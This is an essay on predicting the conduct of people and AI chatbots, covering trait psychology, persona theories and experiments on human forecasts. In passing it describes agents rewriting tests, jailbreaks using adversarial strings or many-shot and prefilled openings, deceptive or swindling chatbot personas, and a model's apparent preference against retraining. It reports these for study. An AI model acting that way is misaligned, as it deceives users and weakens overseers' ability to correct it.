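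Funder and Daniel Ozer also calculated correlations from the results of classic experiments on the power of situations, including studies of bystanders and Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.42 in size, about the same as the supposed ceiling for personality. A later review found that the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments was only 0.21. One fact about a person's circumstances may therefore be no more useful for predicting their behaviour than one fact about their character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few psychologists now defend the strong claim that traits hardly matter.

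Even so, people can easily expect too much of a trait. Funder writes that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in a queue at a government office, but Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. If talkativeness in two situations has a correlation of 0.4, someone in the more talkative half in one has a 63% chance of being in the more talkative half in the other. That tendency is real, but too weak to predict with much confidence who will talk the most.

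### A trait as a spread of behaviour

Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of a person's acts, with a centre and a spread. In the studies behind *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), people reported their behaviour over two to three weeks of ordinary life. In a typical study of this kind, people carry a small electronic device and, several times a day, rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 for extraversion and four other broad traits.

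The typical person in Fleeson's study showed nearly every level of every trait. A person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as emotions did. But people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another.

Later research broadly agrees that the same person's behaviour varies widely, although the amount differs between groups. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, which followed more than 900 people for six days, lasting differences between people accounted for 16% of the variance in extraverted behaviour and 26% for agreeableness and neuroticism. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found larger shares for older adults' behaviour, from 31% to 55%.

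The same share is also the expected correlation between two randomly chosen moments in one person's life, so the 0.2 in the worked example is realistic. If people report their behaviour five times a day, a week's average covers 35 reports. With a correlation of 0.2 between single reports, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.90 between one week's average and the next, in line with Fleeson's result.

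People in these studies rated their own behaviour, so some of the stability could come from a stable self-image or from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. But records that don't depend on self-ratings also show stable differences between people. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* used 28,692 days of smartphone data from 780 people. After training on six days of each person's behaviour, a program could use how often someone opened each app to identify them 35.8% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. However, recognising someone is easier than predicting what they will do in an unfamiliar setting.

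Some of this variation is systematic. Extraverted behaviour rose and fell with the time of day and the number of other people present, and Fleeson found that some people reacted to these cues more than others. How much a person varied was also a stable characteristic. The same average can therefore predict one person's behaviour less reliably than another's.

### If-then patterns

A distribution shows how often someone behaves in a certain way, but not when. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Shoda argue that the situations in which someone behaves that way are part of their personality. In their theory, situations activate a person's beliefs, feelings and goals, which are organised differently in different people. This produces if-then patterns of behaviour. For example, a boy might become aggressive if an adult warns him, but not if another child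 approaches him kindly.

Their main evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. The researchers first asked children and staff to describe certain campers so fully that a listener would know them as well as they did. The descriptions included conditions such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Evidently, people who know someone well do not always expect that person's traits to show in every situation.

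Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them, or gave them time out. The researchers compared each child's behaviour with the average for that situation, because nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then divided the occasions into two samples and checked whether each child's pattern was the same in both.

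After this adjustment, the average correlation between the patterns in the two samples was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If traits were only overall levels, what remained would be noise, and the patterns would not match. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other campers when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly and not especially so after a warning. A single aggression score for each child would not have shown which situations made that child aggressive, which a camp counsellor needed to know.

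The patterns were far from perfectly stable, particularly for friendly talk, and a correlation over five situations is a rough measure for any one child. But they were about as stable when Mischel and Shoda looked only at the three unpleasant situations, at least for verbal aggression (0.48) and compliance (0.45), so the children were not just reacting one way to pleasant events and another way to unpleasant ones.

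Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed data from an earlier study by Mischel and Philip Peake (1982), in which observers recorded how conscientiously 63 college students behaved in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if-then patterns were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for students who considered themselves variable. People who feel that they have a steady character may be noticing that they react the same way each time a situation recurs.

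A single agent therefore need not behave the same way in every situation. Child 28 is one agent, with one memory and one set of concerns, and those concerns may be why the child reacts so differently to a warning and to a friendly approach. The philosopher John Doris similarly distinguishes global traits, which would show in all relevant situations, from local traits, which are limited to narrow ones. For example, a child could be reliably honest on tests but reliably dishonest with money. Someone who sees one agent behind both habits is mistaken only if they also expect the agent to behave the same way in both cases.

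### Why long acquaintance can mislead

The roommates in Dunning's studies had plenty of evidence but were still overconfident, possibly because most of what they had seen took place in only a few settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that lasting differences between people that hold across situations account for 0.2 of the variance in single acts, differences in how people respond to a particular situation account for 0.3, and the rest is momentary. Two acts by the same person then correlate at 0.5 within a situation and at 0.2 between situations.

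A person looks almost perfectly predictable to a forecaster who sees them in only one situation. An average of 25 of their acts in that situation has a correlation of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 25), or 0.96, with another average of 25 acts from the same situation. Its correlation with an average of 25 acts from a different situation is only 0.2 / 0.52, or 0.38, and with a single act from a different situation it is 0.28. Watching the person a thousand more times in the first situation would raise the first correlation almost to 1, but the second could never exceed 0.4.

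This arithmetic applies to any forecaster, including one who has watched an AI agent complete hundreds of tasks in one programming environment. A judgement such as "honest" or "careful" is a reasonable basis for predicting the agent's average conduct over a similar mix of tasks, but a poor one for predicting a single act when the agent gets a new role or new tools. Trait scores from personality tests given to language models are likewise a poor basis for predicting conduct in a setting that the test did not cover.

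Forecasts for a new situation are usually better when they start from how people or comparable systems behave there, then adjust for any known if-then pattern. The human figures are also of limited use for predicting a single model's behaviour. A correlation measures how well behaviour in one situation predicts people's ranking by honesty in another. An evaluator often needs to know how often a particular model will cheat, and that rate can jump in a new setting even if every model keeps its place in the ranking.

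## Theories of what a user is talking to

Theorists disagree about what a chatbot's acts should be attributed to. A person's honest and dishonest acts are attributed to the same person, but a chatbot's could be attributed to the network, to a character that the network generates, or only to the stretch of one conversation in which that character appears. Each answer suggests a different way of using past behaviour in a forecast, and so partly determines whether to expect a model's rate of cheating to jump in a new setting.

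### Many characters and no player

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared models like GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to the laws of physics. The network computes how a text is likely to continue, much as physical laws determine what follows from a starting state. Janus calls the network a simulator and the characters in the text simulacra. In this view, only the characters have goals. The network will write a villain's plan or the villain's downfall, depending on which fits the story.

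According to janus, people drew conclusions about GPT-3 as a whole from behaviour that depended on the prompt, and so they were repeatedly surprised when a different prompt revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed. On this account, the model is like the laws of physics and the character it produces is like a student governed by them. One student's failed exam doesn't show that every student governed by the same laws will fail. Similarly, a test result describes one character under one prompt, and a forecaster is not justified in extending it to the whole model.

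Some people who accept all this still imagine an actor behind the characters who wants only to play roles or predict text well. We would expect such an agent to try to make its text easier to predict and to resist being switched off. But in pre-training the network only predicts text that already exists, so nothing rewards it for influencing what comes next. janus saw no evidence for the actor and thought the idea led to dubious predictions.

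Most people started using language models later, through ChatGPT, which presents a single polite character. *Janus Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes ChatGPT as no more advanced than its predecessors, only better at hiding how alien they all are.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer two descriptions of a chatbot and recommend switching between them. In the simpler one, the chatbot plays a character. In the more exact one, it maintains many possible characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each reply rules some out.

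Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot gives consistent answers without having picked one. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. They add that this is easy to fix by letting the model write the object down in a hidden note. A model that writes out private reasoning before it replies could therefore be more committed to one object, or one role, than the chatbots of 2023.

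Regenerating replies can also help a tester work out why a chatbot has given false information. If the chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely, whereas if it is repeating outdated information, they will be much the same each time, as when a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup keeps naming France as champions. A chatbot playing a deceptive character may also be consistent with any one listener, but it has to tell different lies to people who know different things. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot selling cars lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A tester who played only the first buyer would find the chatbot honest about mileage, and would have to play the second buyer too to catch it lying about that.

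The role can also change during a conversation, because the conversation soon outweighs the short description in the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened users and declared its love for them in February 2023. They think the model has no true self for such episodes to reveal: "it is role-play all the way down." They still think role-play can do harm, because a chatbot with access to email that plays a swindler can take real money from its victim.

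Both accounts predict large differences between contexts, but neither quantifies them. Both mainly concern models that have only been pre-trained. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their description fits a model after post-training, when the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down.

### One character, refined by training

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the idea to finished chatbots. It has four steps:

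1. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas. This includes many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative.
2. Post-training works like evidence about which version is the right one. Each training example pairs an input with a response. Versions of the Assistant that would have given that response become more probable, and versions that would not become less so.
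3. The result is a narrower distribution over versions of the Assistant. Chance and context still affect which version appears in a given conversation.
4. The traits of the Assistant largely determine what the chatbot does. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona that stays the same in every context. Someone can get a chatbot to answer harmful questions by first showing it a long series of examples of the Assistant answering them. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as overwhelming evidence, within that conversation, that this Assistant complies with everything.

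They also don't claim that the network always writes as the Assistant. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python code. The network had apparently treated the message as part of a program and continued it. Knowing the Assistant's personality would not have helped anyone predict that reply.

Marks and colleagues think, though, that in most conversations it makes sense to reason about the Assistant much as one would about a person, even if it is unwise to reason about the network that way. A reader can discuss what Hamlet wants without believing that the paper wants anything. The network represents the Assistant's beliefs, aims and preferences, as it does Linda's and David's, so a forecaster who knows these can work out what the Assistant will do in an unfamiliar situation. For example, they argue that if Claude prefers not to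 answer harmful requests, it will probably also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

They recommend the same kind of reasoning about the effects of training. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep its system prompt secret. Training it to answer "I don't know" teaches it to say something untrue, so the theory predicts that the Assistant will become more willing to lie in general. Training it to answer that it can't share the prompt would keep the secret without that side effect.

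Some of their evidence comes from chatbots that describe themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Probably nobody trained it to say this, but a human shopkeeper in a story might say something like it.

In another case, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, in which the Assistant reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Someone who took this as a confession would expect Claude to try to make paperclips in other situations. Marks and colleagues think it far more likely that the network produced a plausible secret for an AI character, based on stories in its training data.

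### What might lie behind the Assistant

The theory is most useful for forecasting if the Assistant explains nearly everything the chatbot does. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether it does and describe a range of possibilities. The table adds what each would mean for a forecaster.

| View | What produces the behaviour | Is knowing the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The network runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, with no aims of its own | Yes, apart from faults and simple filters |
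| Faithful actor | Another humanlike persona plays the Assistant as realistically as it can | Yes, while the actor stays in the role |
| Unfaithful actor | Another humanlike persona plays the Assistant but bends the role to its own aims | No, the actor's aims matter too |
| Router | A simple mechanism switches between personas | No, the forecaster must also know what causes a switch |
| Author | The network writes a whole story in which the Assistant is a character | No, the plot may change the Assistant |
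| Shoggoth | The network has alien aims and wears the Assistant as a mask | No, the mask may slip |

The router may be a more instructive case here than the shoggoth, the monster from horror fiction that gets the most attention. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and then switch to a livelier persona. Each persona would behave like an ordinary character, and none would need to care about keeping anyone's attention. The system as a whole would still act to keep users' attention, and an evaluator who studied one persona closely could miss this.

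In another example from Marks and colleagues, a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know. Both would give the answer the developers trained for, but they lead to different predictions. A lying Alice may lie about other things. Bob would be truthful but wouldn't know about the 2022 World Cup either, so a tester could try to tell the two apart by asking about it right after the Olympics question.

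On the story view, the Assistant may be sincerely helpful today and still become corrupt later in the plot, as the main character of the television series *Breaking Bad* does. Its present traits would not reveal this, because the corruption is part of the plot and not something the Assistant plans.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that the Assistant explains most of a chatbot's behaviour. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has. Second, the network can probably fit the training more easily by reusing a character it can already write than by developing new aims. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in post-training, which suggests that post-training adds little, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities.

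Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, can produce goal-directed behaviour even when the system has no characters to draw on, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. Developers have been using much more of it on language models. A reader commenting on the post by Marks and colleagues argued that as this training grows, distinguishing the Assistant from the network becomes misleading. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* says persona theory is already an incomplete account of how AI behaves. Marks and colleagues say they are more confident about the theory's importance for current models than about how complete it is or whether it will hold for future ones.

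### A coin flip in the user's words

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear in text that the Assistant is not writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who asks it to do one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which is among the tasks this model most prefers. If it lands tails, the task is to write a program to poison a city's water supply, which is among those it least prefers. The message ends just before the user announces the result.

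The network continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers then built 50 versions from five preferred and five disliked tasks, assigning each task sometimes to heads and sometimes to tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, while the same model before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%.

Post-training had therefore affected more than the Assistant's own lines. This counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which a finished chatbot still only predicts text. But several other views can explain it. The network may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may be writing stories that turn out as the Assistant would want, or the Assistant's traits may be spreading to other characters. In the poisoning example, a simple tendency to avoid harmful text could also produce the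 result.

The coin test is modest evidence that a preference can carry over to a very unusual context. Helpfulness did not carry over when Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that usually marks a user's message. The model continued the request as if it were a line in a data file instead of writing the poem. A forecaster who had learned from ordinary chats that Claude is helpful would have predicted the coin result correctly but wrongly expected a poem.

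### Whether the theory can fail

Under this theory, chatbots should behave like characters in the training data, but they sometimes behave unlike any such character. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct.

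Marks and colleagues explain such cases as faulty writing of a humanlike character. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Either way, the author is trying to write a character. It would be a mistake to read the line as that character's speech only if the number were there for some other reason, such as to send a coded message. By this reasoning, a chatbot that miscounts letters is not evidence against the theory, because the network that writes the character probably cannot count them either.

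This defence could protect the theory from almost anything if every strange reply counts as bad writing. It is also hard to find behaviour that fits no persona, because the theory allows nonhuman personas, such as fictional robots and earlier chatbots. The individual explanations can be tested, however:

- If the network cannot count the letters, it should also fail when it writes as a different character. If a fictional schoolteacher written by the same network reliably counted them, ignorance could not be the explanation.
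- Ignorance cannot explain the sum, because the private reasoning had it right. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network expects the Assistant both to be knowledgeable and to say no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. If so, rewording the question so that it doesn't invite a yes or no should remove the contradiction.
- Certain meaningless strings of characters can make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting an author drunk. The strings work by making the reply open with something like agreement, after which the network continues in the same spirit. Putting an agreeable opening into the reply without any strange string is a common way to get the same result, which supports this part of the explanation.

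Even if all of these explanations held up, they were made after the fact and would not have helped a forecaster. Anyone who asked what a knowledgeable Assistant would say about 3 + 5 = 8 would have predicted a plain yes. Marks and colleagues accept that the theory covers what the Assistant is trying to do, and that the network's limits affect how well it does it. Forecasting behaviour therefore requires knowing both the Assistant's aims and the network's limits.

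A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that much of the evidence would have seemed to fit the theory whichever way it had come out. The commenter's example was emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code start behaving badly in other ways. If the models had kept behaving well, the commenter argued, one could have said that this fit the theory too, because most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained.

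One author replied that the code in the training examples looked malicious, and that it would have been "insane" to count the opposite result in the theory's favour. The reader still disagreed about the code, but admitted that in another experiment the opposite result would have been harder for the theory to explain. In that experiment, models trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century. The reader proposed that researchers write down what the theory predicts before they see the results.

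Marks and colleagues leave stating and testing such predictions to future work. Their claim that the theory helps people predict chatbots rests on their own experience over several years. They report that the theory did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not record and score forecasts. Their experience deserves some weight because they have seen far more of Claude's behaviour than most people have. But the students who predicted their roommates' behaviour in studies by Dunning and colleagues also had plenty of experience, and they were overconfident.

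### Whether a persona is stable enough to be a unit

To predict a chatbot's behaviour from its persona, a forecaster must be able to recognise the same persona again. Philosophers treat this as part of the individuation problem, the question of which processes in a language model, if any, belong to the same mind. Hardware is a poor basis for answering it, since successive messages in one conversation may go to computers in different states, and one computer may handle many conversations at once.

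Beckmann and Butlin think three other candidates are serious. The first is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation could contain two minds in succession. The third is the machinery behind a persona wherever it appears, so every conversation with the same persona would involve the same mind.

These proposals can differ about minds but lead to the same predictions of behaviour. Phineas Gage was a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his head. People usually describe him as one person with a new character, although those who knew him said he was no longer Gage. Under either description, his employer had reason to stop relying on what he was like before. Similarly, when a chatbot changes character halfway through a conversation, a forecast depends on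 whether the new character is stable and will appear again, not on whether we call this one mind or two.

Beckmann and Butlin assess the evidence for three claims about stability. They consider it well supported that certain patterns of activity in the network correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, and that strengthening one of these patterns changes the model's behaviour in most contexts. There is less evidence that a few such patterns can describe the whole range of characters. It comes from one study of three openly available models, which also identified an "Assistant Axis" that separates the usual Assistant from other characters.

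The most important claim for forecasting is that the model tends to settle into a few distinct personas. If it does, a forecaster could learn how each persona behaves and what brings it out, which would be harder if the characters blended into one another. Beckmann and Butlin find only partial evidence for distinct personas, and only for three of them: the Assistant, a malicious persona, and Aura, which they named after the philosopher David Chalmers's term for the conscious being that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot.

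They also ran a small experiment on what keeps a persona going. As a model processes a conversation, it stores the results of earlier computations and uses them to write later replies. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into Aura and, without changing the text, edited the stored results for only the model's own past replies to be more like the Assistant's. When they then asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version called itself a language model every time. Across twelve other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

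This evidence comes from one model in one conversation, but it suggests that the traces of a persona's earlier replies help sustain it. Those traces don't normally carry over to a new conversation, so a persona that has lasted fifty replies may be gone when the user starts another one.

A model can play a role without taking on a new persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an Assistant asked to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a new role will change all of a model's behavior, or that it will change only the style.

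A user can also avoid the question of minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside. A user can take this stance towards a chatbot for one conversation and start afresh in the next. If the chatbot has agreed with everything so far, the user can treat it as wanting to please and predict that it will agree again. To predict whether it will flatter other users, it helps to take what Dennett called the design stance and ask how developers built it. If they trained it on ratings from people who preferred agreeable answers, flattery should be common.

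Goldstein and Lederman apply the intentional stance to the model in each conversation. They expect it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals set out in the prompt. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this approach would fail to predict Aura, which can appear without anyone asking for it, and that a forecaster who kept track of personas would do better. Their reply is plausible, but both it and the claim that persona selection is useful are arguments about accuracy that nobody has yet tested with scored forecasts.

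### How the two views fit together

The persona selection model starts from a distribution over characters but advises people to reason about a single character. This is consistent if post-training has made the distribution narrow. Beckmann and Butlin consider the extreme case, in which training removes every persona except the Assistant. Reasoning about one character would then give the same forecasts as reasoning about the distribution, provided the Assistant's behaviour also varied little between contexts.

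When the distribution is wider, reasoning about one character can still work within a conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that under a certain system prompt a chatbot has an 80% chance of starting a conversation as a careful Assistant, which invents 1% of its references, and a 20% chance of starting as a careless one, which invents 40%. Whichever version appears stays until the conversation ends. The chance that the first reference is invented is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%, or 8.8%. A forecaster who knows these figures can use Bayes' rule to update on what happens next:

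| Seen so far in this conversation | Chance that this Assistant is careless | Chance that the next reference here is invented | Chance that the first reference in a new conversation is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| One invented reference | 91% | 36% | 8.8% |
| Ten sound references | 0.2% | 1.1% | 8.8% |

A user who has seen ten sound references is right to think of this Assistant as careful and to trust the eleventh. But if the user opens a new conversation, the chance of an invented reference is eight times as high as the 1.1% the user may still expect.

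## Experiments that compare people's predictions with what models did

Researchers have asked people to predict what a language model will do, then compared the predictions with what it did. Most of these predictions are about competence, meaning whether the model will get an answer right. Fewer are about conduct, meaning what the model does when it has a choice, such as whether to take a risk or flatter a user. Someone can predict competence well and conduct badly, or the reverse. For example, knowing that an agent can fix most faulty programs isn't enough to predict whether it will rewrite the tests when it can't fix one.

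The errors can also come from two different assumptions. One is that the model is unified, which leads people to expect the behavior they saw in one context to appear in another. People may also assume the model is humanlike and expect it to do what a person would do, even if they have never seen it do anything. A forecaster who drops one of these assumptions may still hold the other.

### From one answer to another question

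Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, which cover subjects from law to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates.

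Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that connects the answer someone has seen to their expectation for another question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then used more pairs like those.

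In a test on 492 further pairs, BERT was given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, and correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A rule that used only whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time, and GPT-4, given ten examples, was right 64% of the time. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that a program can partly learn from the wording of the questions.

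Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicts a 46% chance that a model's wrong answer to one question will change someone's estimate of how it will do on the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. The questions' difficulty also seems to matter. Seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour does little to raise people's confidence that it can answer a complex chemistry question, but if it gets the colour question wrong, they are likely to doubt that it can.

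Participants seem to have treated the model more like a person with several abilities, some of which go together, than like one with a single general level of ability. Someone who assumed a single level would have revised their estimate for nearly every pair, at least slightly.

That assumption can still mislead them. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of an increase in income people would spend, but then got basic arithmetic wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to the economics question had become more confident about the arithmetic. The model also kept track of three footballers as they swapped positions, but failed on an almost identical question about the same players. The arithmetic failure would surprise someone who expected human patterns of ability, while the football failure would surprise almost anyone who generalised from one question to the other,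 even very cautiously.

Researchers may make similar mistakes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of human participants, warns that a model's humanlike answers can lead researchers to expect humanlike performance on related tasks. For example, they might expect a model that correctly defines "metaphor" to recognise metaphors. But models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that would be easy for a person who understood it. This is a reason to suspect that professional evaluators generalise badly, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

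### When a better model is harder to judge

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can be less accurate in use, because people choose what to use it for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably give it single-variable problems too, and it will get them wrong. A user of the first model may quickly learn to give it only arithmetic.

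To look for this effect, they scored eight models on pairs of questions. For each pair, BERT estimated *b*, the probability a person would assign to the model's second answer being correct after seeing its first. The score was *b* if the second answer was correct and α(1 − *b*) if it was wrong, where α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided each model's total by the largest score possible for that model. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right is above 50%, while an α of 99 raises that threshold to 99%.

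At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes would have serious consequences.

The reversal is small, and it depends on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The score also doesn't account for how often each model is wrong. At the 99% threshold, correct answers hardly count, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about a wrong answer. For both models, people would give a wrong answer slightly more than a 60% chance of being right. But a better model gives fewer wrong answers. If, hypothetically, GPT-4 were wrong 30% of the time and Alpaca 60%, people would still trust about half as many wrong answers from GPT-4.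 The safer conclusion is that greater capability didn't make the remaining mistakes any easier to predict.

### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) offers a theory of why some answers change people's expectations more than others. It suggests that people use an ability model, in which an agent has one level of ability, each task has one level of difficulty, and success is more likely when the agent is more able or the task is easier. The model also assumes that solving a hard problem is especially good evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one of low ability.

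Suppose, with invented figures, that an able agent solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 70% and 20%. A forecaster who initially thinks that an agent is equally likely to be able or weak should revise as follows:

| What the agent does | Chance that it is able | Chance that it solves another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% | 50% |
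| Solves an easy problem | 58% | 43% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Fails an easy problem | 14% | 26% |

This is a sensible way to judge a pupil, and school test scoring relies on similar models. It can go wrong with an AI if the forecaster misjudges which problems are easy for the AI. In the theory, perceived difficulty is λ times the difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times the true difficulty for the AI. A forecaster with a λ of 0 judges the difficulty correctly, while one with a λ of 1 assumes that each problem is as hard for the AI as it is for humans.

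This theory separates the assumption that an AI is unified from the assumption that it is humanlike more clearly than the other studies do. The first is the belief that the AI has a single level of ability, and λ measures the second. Someone with a λ of 0 could still believe in a single level of ability and predict well, as long as the AI's performance followed a single scale of difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the ones that almost every adult solved.

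In the main experiment, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten problems, and 911 others predicted whether ChatGPT had. Everyone tried to solve the problems first, and they earned more for accurate predictions. Neither group knew about the other.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that when the share of adults who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, predicted success rates were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). ChatGPT's actual success rate was only about 1 point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

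On average, people predicted that ChatGPT would solve 80% of the problems, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, and forecasting 80% for every problem would have been more accurate. These errors came from expecting the wrong variation between tasks rather than too little, so it would be a mistake to blame them on the single-character view.

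The slope for ChatGPT may have been shallower because people thought it was good at maths and would still solve many hard problems, not because they thought a problem's difficulty for humans affected it less. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at the most optimistic tenth of those who predicted a person's answers. This group's slope was −0.35, nearly the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

#### Revising a prediction

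In the next part of the experiment, about 800 people predicted whether ChatGPT had solved one of ten hard problems. They then saw its answer to another problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, and predicted again. As the theory implies, they became more optimistic after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and more pessimistic after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

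The reported slopes imply that success on a hard task raised predictions by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. People made the same kinds of adjustment when judging another person, and in that case they had good reason to. But how hard a task is for humans barely predicted ChatGPT's performance, so the adjustments had little basis when people judged ChatGPT.

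Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that the effect may have been weaker after failures because people also generalise directly between similar problems, as Vafa's participants seem to have done. Failing an easy problem suggests low ability, but an easy problem is unlike the hard one that participants had to predict, so the two effects partly cancel out. After a success on a hard problem, the two effects reinforce each other. If so, people combine a general judgement of ability with something closer to the distribution view.

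#### Absurd mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a user's question with prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. People have checked the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is to give good advice about a different question. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but the first is a more understandable mistake.

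The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations like these, in which two users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers, but one answer was more reasonable than the other. They asked parents how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand in the same way. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each saw three successful conversations and two failures. One group saw the reasonable failures and the other the unreasonable ones. After each conversation, they estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly.

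The unreasonable failures lowered these estimates by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it. Because so few people used the chatbot, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in estimates.

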